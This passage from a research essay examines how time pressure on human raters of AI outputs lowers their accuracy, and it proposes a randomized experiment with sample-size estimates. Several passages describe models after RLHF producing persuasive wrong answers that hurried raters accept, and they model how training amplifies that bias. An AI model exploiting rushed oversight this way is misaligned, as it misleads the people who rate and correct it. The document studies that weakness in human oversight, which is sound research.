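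### Searching instead of reading

A rater who wants to check one claim doesn't have to read the whole text. Brysbaert cites the reading researcher Ronald Carver, who estimated that people skim at 450 words a minute and scan for particular words at 650. Brysbaert doubts that skimming differs from ordinary reading but accepts that scanning does. At 650 words a minute, a 3,750-word passage still takes almost six minutes, twice the limit in the 2024 study.

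A browser's search function is much faster. Pang and colleagues encouraged people in their speed test to use it, and included some control questions that people could answer by searching, such as who spoke a certain line. In 45 seconds, people got 83.8% of the control questions right and 48.2% of the real ones. Searching therefore works very well when the rater knows which words to look for and the answer is next to them.

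Other workers, who had read the full texts, judged how much of the text each question required. About 26% of their judgments on easier questions, and 19% on harder ones, were that a sentence or two was enough. Another 22% on easier questions and 26% on harder ones were that a reader needed at least a third of the text. A third of a 3,750-word passage takes more than five minutes to read. If those judgments are right, three minutes is too short for about a quarter of the questions, even if the rater goes straight to the relevant part. The workers often disagreed, so these shares are rough. A model can also shorten the search by quoting the right passage in its argument, though a misleading argument will contain the wrong one.

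Commercial raters usually have less text in front of them, but the proof that a claim is false may be anywhere on the web. The table's rate of 67 words a minute makes the 15-minute timer look very generous because it leaves out everything the rater has to find and read elsewhere.

### Time needed against time allowed

A better common scale is the time a full check would take divided by the time allowed. A ratio above one means there isn't enough time for a full check. The table gives rough ratios for the cases where we have some basis for an estimate.

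| Case | Time needed | Time allowed | Ratio | Basis for the time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 reading task, whole passage | 17 min | 3 min | 5.5 | Reading speed |
| 2024 reading task, a third of the passage | 6 min | 3 min | 2 | Reading speed |
| AI answers at Google | 10 min | 2 or 3 min | 3.3 to 5 | Ed Stackhouse's estimate |
| YouTube rating at Telus | 10 min | 5 min | 2 | Time one rater spent |
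| Two responses at GlobalLogic | 24 min | 30 min | 0.8 | Reading speed, plus ten claims at 2 min each |
| The same, after the cut | 24 min | 15 min | 1.6 | As above |
| The same, with a five-minute timer | 24 min | 5 min | 4.8 | As above |

Measured in words per minute, the 2024 reading task appears almost 19 times as demanding as the GlobalLogic comparison with a 15-minute timer. By the ratio used here, it is somewhere between slightly more demanding and three and a half times as demanding, and the tightest commercial timers fall in the same range as the study.

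Each figure has a weakness. Nobody knows how many claims a GlobalLogic response contained, and a rater with five claims to check instead of ten would need 14 minutes, just inside the 15-minute timer. Raters gave figures for items they complained about, not typical ones. In one extreme case, a rater told Insider that a 60-second task needed three hours of research, a ratio of 180. The study's ratios should be more representative because they use the average passage, but they depend on how much of it a rater has to read.

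"A full check" may also mean different things. Android Central's *Google Bard's human trainers claim they are frustrated with 'convoluted' tasks* also notes that Google's guidelines did not require a "rigorous fact check", so a rater who follows them needs less than Stackhouse's ten minutes. This lowers the ratio, but the errors that a rigorous check would have caught still reach Google's data.

### An average target and a cap of the same length

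Many commercial limits apply to a rater's average time per item, while the studies capped the time for each item. Suppose that half of a rater's items need four minutes for a full check and half need 16. The rater can check everything fully under a ten-minute average, but under a ten-minute cap has to abandon every 16-minute item with six minutes of work left.

We can roughly estimate how many more errors raters miss by stopping early with the random-search formula used earlier for radiologists. If a full check misses 10% of errors, a rater who stops after ten of the 16 minutes would miss about 24%. Across easy and hard items together, the miss rate would rise from 10% to 17%.

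Most of this harm comes from lost time rather than lost flexibility. Under the ten-minute cap, the rater spends an average of seven minutes per item. A rater with a seven-minute average target could divide the time freely, and would do best with about five minutes for each easy item and nine for each hard one. That rater would miss about 16% of errors, practically the same as under the cap. In this example, a ten-minute cap is therefore about as strict as a seven-minute average. The cap and the equally strict average would be closer if the items were more alike, and equal if all items took the same time.

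An average also gives less freedom if a manager checks it often. At ten minutes per item, a rater has to finish six items an hour. In about one hour out of three, four or more of the six would be hard, and checking all six would take at least 72 minutes. The standard deviation of the time needed is about 15 minutes for an hour's items, or a quarter of the hour, but 42 minutes for a full day of 48 items, or less than a tenth of the day. The Indian annotation centers counted items every hour, so their annotators had less chance to balance easy items against hard ones than under a daily target.

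Raters also don't know how hard their later items will be, so someone who meets a hard item early in the day may cut the check short in case they can't make up the time.

### Pay, shifts, screening and second raters

Study participants usually earn more for being right. Wen and colleagues paid an extra $1.50 for a correct reading judgment, and nobody lost future work for being slow. A commercial rater on $14 an hour who spends ten minutes on a five-minute item may work the extra five minutes unpaid, losing $1.17, with no bonus if the judgment improves. Quality scores give raters some incentive to be careful, but only to the extent that someone checks the item.

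This difference should make commercial raters hurry more than study participants who have the same number of minutes. But the bonus in the 2024 study would not have paid for much extra checking. At 57% accuracy, a reading rater earned an average of $2.36 for three minutes' work. Another three minutes on the same item could have raised accuracy by at most 43 percentage points, worth 65 cents. Even without a time limit, a rater who cared only about money would have submitted the answer and looked for other work. Raters who earn a fixed amount per item will still hurry when the time limit is removed.

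Incentives can change the results even when the time stays the same. Judges in the two-turn debate study made fewer mistakes after Parrish and colleagues raised the confidence level at which answering was worthwhile from 60% to 75%. A commercial rater who risks a lockout for skipping items has less freedom to avoid mistakes by not answering when unsure.

Study sessions are also much shorter than shifts. The reading raters in the 2024 study made 20 to 30 judgments each in the main comparisons, which took 60 to 90 minutes. A rater with a five-minute timer judges up to 96 items in an eight-hour day, and does the same the next day. The longer hours should bring both fatigue, which lowers accuracy, and practice, which raises it. In the single-turn debate study, Parrish and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about four percentage points between a judge's first ten tasks and last ten. In the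 radiology records, busy shifts were associated with errors, but nobody seems to have published comparable data for people who rate AI outputs, so it is unclear whether practice or fatigue has the larger effect.

Studies also tend to select their participants strictly. Pang and colleagues kept 45 of 148 applicants, and Wen and colleagues dropped half of their programmers. Screening removes the people most likely to make careless mistakes, which should make studies look better than ordinary commercial work, but contractors screen too, and GlobalLogic's super raters usually have a higher degree. A bigger difference may be how well the screening fits the task, because someone who lacks the background needs longer to check the same answer. The 2024 programming raters all knew Python, while Fortune (2023) reported that Google's raters assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state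 laws without specific expertise.

Commercial projects may also collect more than one judgment per item or have a reviewer check the first. This helps less than it seems when raters are often wrong. If each of three raters independently accepts a wrong output 30% of the time, a majority accepts it 22% of the time. If each accepts it 47% of the time, the majority does so 46% of the time, so voting barely helps. At 57%, the majority accepts it 60% of the time, which is worse than relying on one rater. If time pressure raised each rater's rate from 47% to 57%, voting would therefore widen the effect from 10 points to 15.

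Requiring two raters to approve each output would cut acceptance to 22% and 32% in the last two cases, but it would also reject more correct outputs. All of these figures hold only if raters make mistakes independently. A persuasive wrong answer is likely to fool several raters for the same reason, so a second opinion would add less. A reviewer with plenty of time would be more useful than another rater with the same short time limit.

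### Evidence and hypotheses about hurried raters

The claim that commercial timers distort AI training depends on several steps, some better supported than others. Experiments show that with less time, radiologists can miss more findings and students judging newspaper articles can accept more irrelevant material. Workers' accounts and a few documents show that some commercial timers are short. But no published experiment seems to have varied the time raters get to judge the same AI-style answers, apart from the small debate pilot, which used arguments written by humans.

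Two papers from 2026 are relevant to the missing step, but neither measured it. Ghafouri and colleagues write that time pressure encourages snap judgments. In that sentence they cite a 1981 paper on how wording affects choices and a 2022 paper on RLHF, neither of which is an experiment with timers. Their own analysis is about inconsistency. When they removed the least consistent annotators from one dataset, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Unreliable rating can therefore have large consequences, but their data can't show how much of the unreliability comes from haste.

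Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most of the evidence behind their hypothesis about stressed raters comes from content moderation, not from people comparing chatbot answers. Their model is still useful for time pressure because it applies to any condition that shifts judgments in one direction. If raters prefer an answer with probability p₀ in normal conditions, and a fraction f of judgments come from conditions that change this probability by δ, the average becomes

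p = p₀ + fδ.

For example, suppose that hurrying affects 30% of judgments and makes raters ten points more likely to choose a fluent wrong answer over a right one. The average rate of choosing the wrong answer rises from 50% to 53%, and the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers grows from zero to 0.12. Training can then amplify this gap. In the idealized version that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyze, the odds of producing the favored answer rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ at 0.5 the odds rise by 27%, and with λ at 0.1 they more than triple. The 30% and ten-point figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity for hurried raters.

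The paper also lists findings that would count against its hypothesis, such as ratings that stay stable through a session once researchers account for the topic, the model version and the instructions. A vendor could similarly look for effects of time pressure by checking whether raters who are behind on an hourly target approve more of the remaining items. The result would be hard to interpret, because raters often fall behind when their items are difficult. Randomly assigning the time limits avoids this problem.

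### An experiment to measure the effect

The experiment would randomly assign raters to three groups. The first would have a production-like average target, with a running average on the screen and a small pay deduction for falling behind over a session. The second would have the same number of minutes as a cap on each item, after which the item closes and the rater has to answer. The third would have no limit and would earn an hourly wage plus a bonus for accuracy, so that checking for longer doesn't reduce pay. The first two groups should have similar hourly earnings and the same accuracy bonus, because differences in pay could otherwise look like effects of time.

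Raters in all three groups would judge outputs from the same model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version wrote them. The items should vary in length and difficulty, because an average and a cap have the same effect when every item takes equally long. AI answers of a few hundred words, with web access for checking, would be closer to commercial work than QuALITY passages. The set should include equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, to show whether hurried raters become worse at telling them apart or just more likely to approve. For questions with two options, the researchers should randomize which comes first. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this as a check for satisficing, because raters who stop at the first acceptable answer will favor whichever they see first.

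Suppose that unhurried raters accept 47% of wrong outputs, which is about the rate for the earlier model in one of the 2024 reading comparisons, and that a time limit raises this to 57%. The number of judgments needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

which gives about 390 judgments of wrong outputs.

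Testing whether time pressure changes the effect of RLHF requires more judgments. For example, RLHF might raise acceptance of wrong outputs by 24 points among raters with a time limit but only 14 among those without one. This ten-point difference depends on four acceptance rates instead of two, so its variance is twice as large and each combination of group and model version needs twice as many judgments.

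| Aim | Judgments of wrong outputs needed |
|---|---|
| Detect 47% against 57% between two groups | 390 per group |
| The same, corrected for comparing all three groups with one another | 520 per group |
| Detect a ten-point difference in the effect of RLHF | 780 per combination, or 4,680 for all six |
| Show that two groups differ by less than five points | 1,700 per group |

The last row matters if the average target turns out to be harmless. With 390 judgments in each group, a measured difference of zero would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, so it would be weak evidence that the groups were the same. The debate pilot had a similar problem when it found little difference between its time limits.

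All of these numbers treat judgments as independent, but one lenient rater may make 20 similar mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction, the Kish design effect, for raters who work at the same vendor. It also works for repeated judgments by one person. The required number of judgments grows by a factor of

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. With 20 judgments of wrong outputs each and a correlation of 0.05, D is 1.95. The 390 judgments become about 760 and require 38 raters in each group. If the correlation is 0.1, the experiment needs about 1,130 judgments and 57 raters per group. A pilot would have to measure the correlation, since there is no good published figure for this kind of work.

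The correction should be smaller for the effect of RLHF, because every rater judges both versions of the model and a generally lenient rater is lenient toward both. Using the same outputs in every group also prevents a few unusually persuasive outputs from favoring one time limit over another. But if the set of outputs were small, the results would apply only to similar outputs, no matter how many raters there were.

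A test of the time limits alone would be affordable. With 760 wrong and 760 right outputs per group, a five-minute limit, and an average of 12 minutes for unhurried raters, it would take about 560 hours, compared with 150 in the 2024 study, and cost around $17,000 at $30 an hour. The full comparison of RLHF effects would take about 1,140 hours and cost $34,000, before any correction for repeated judgments.

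No short study can reproduce a full-time rater's fatigue or fear of losing the job. A contractor could come closer by randomly assigning different timers to its own raters for a week and adding outputs with known errors to their queues. If one item in 20 were such an output, a rater who judges 96 items a day would judge about 24 of these outputs in a five-day week, which would raise D to 2.15 if the correlation is 0.05. The main comparison would then need about 840 judgments from 35 raters for each timer.
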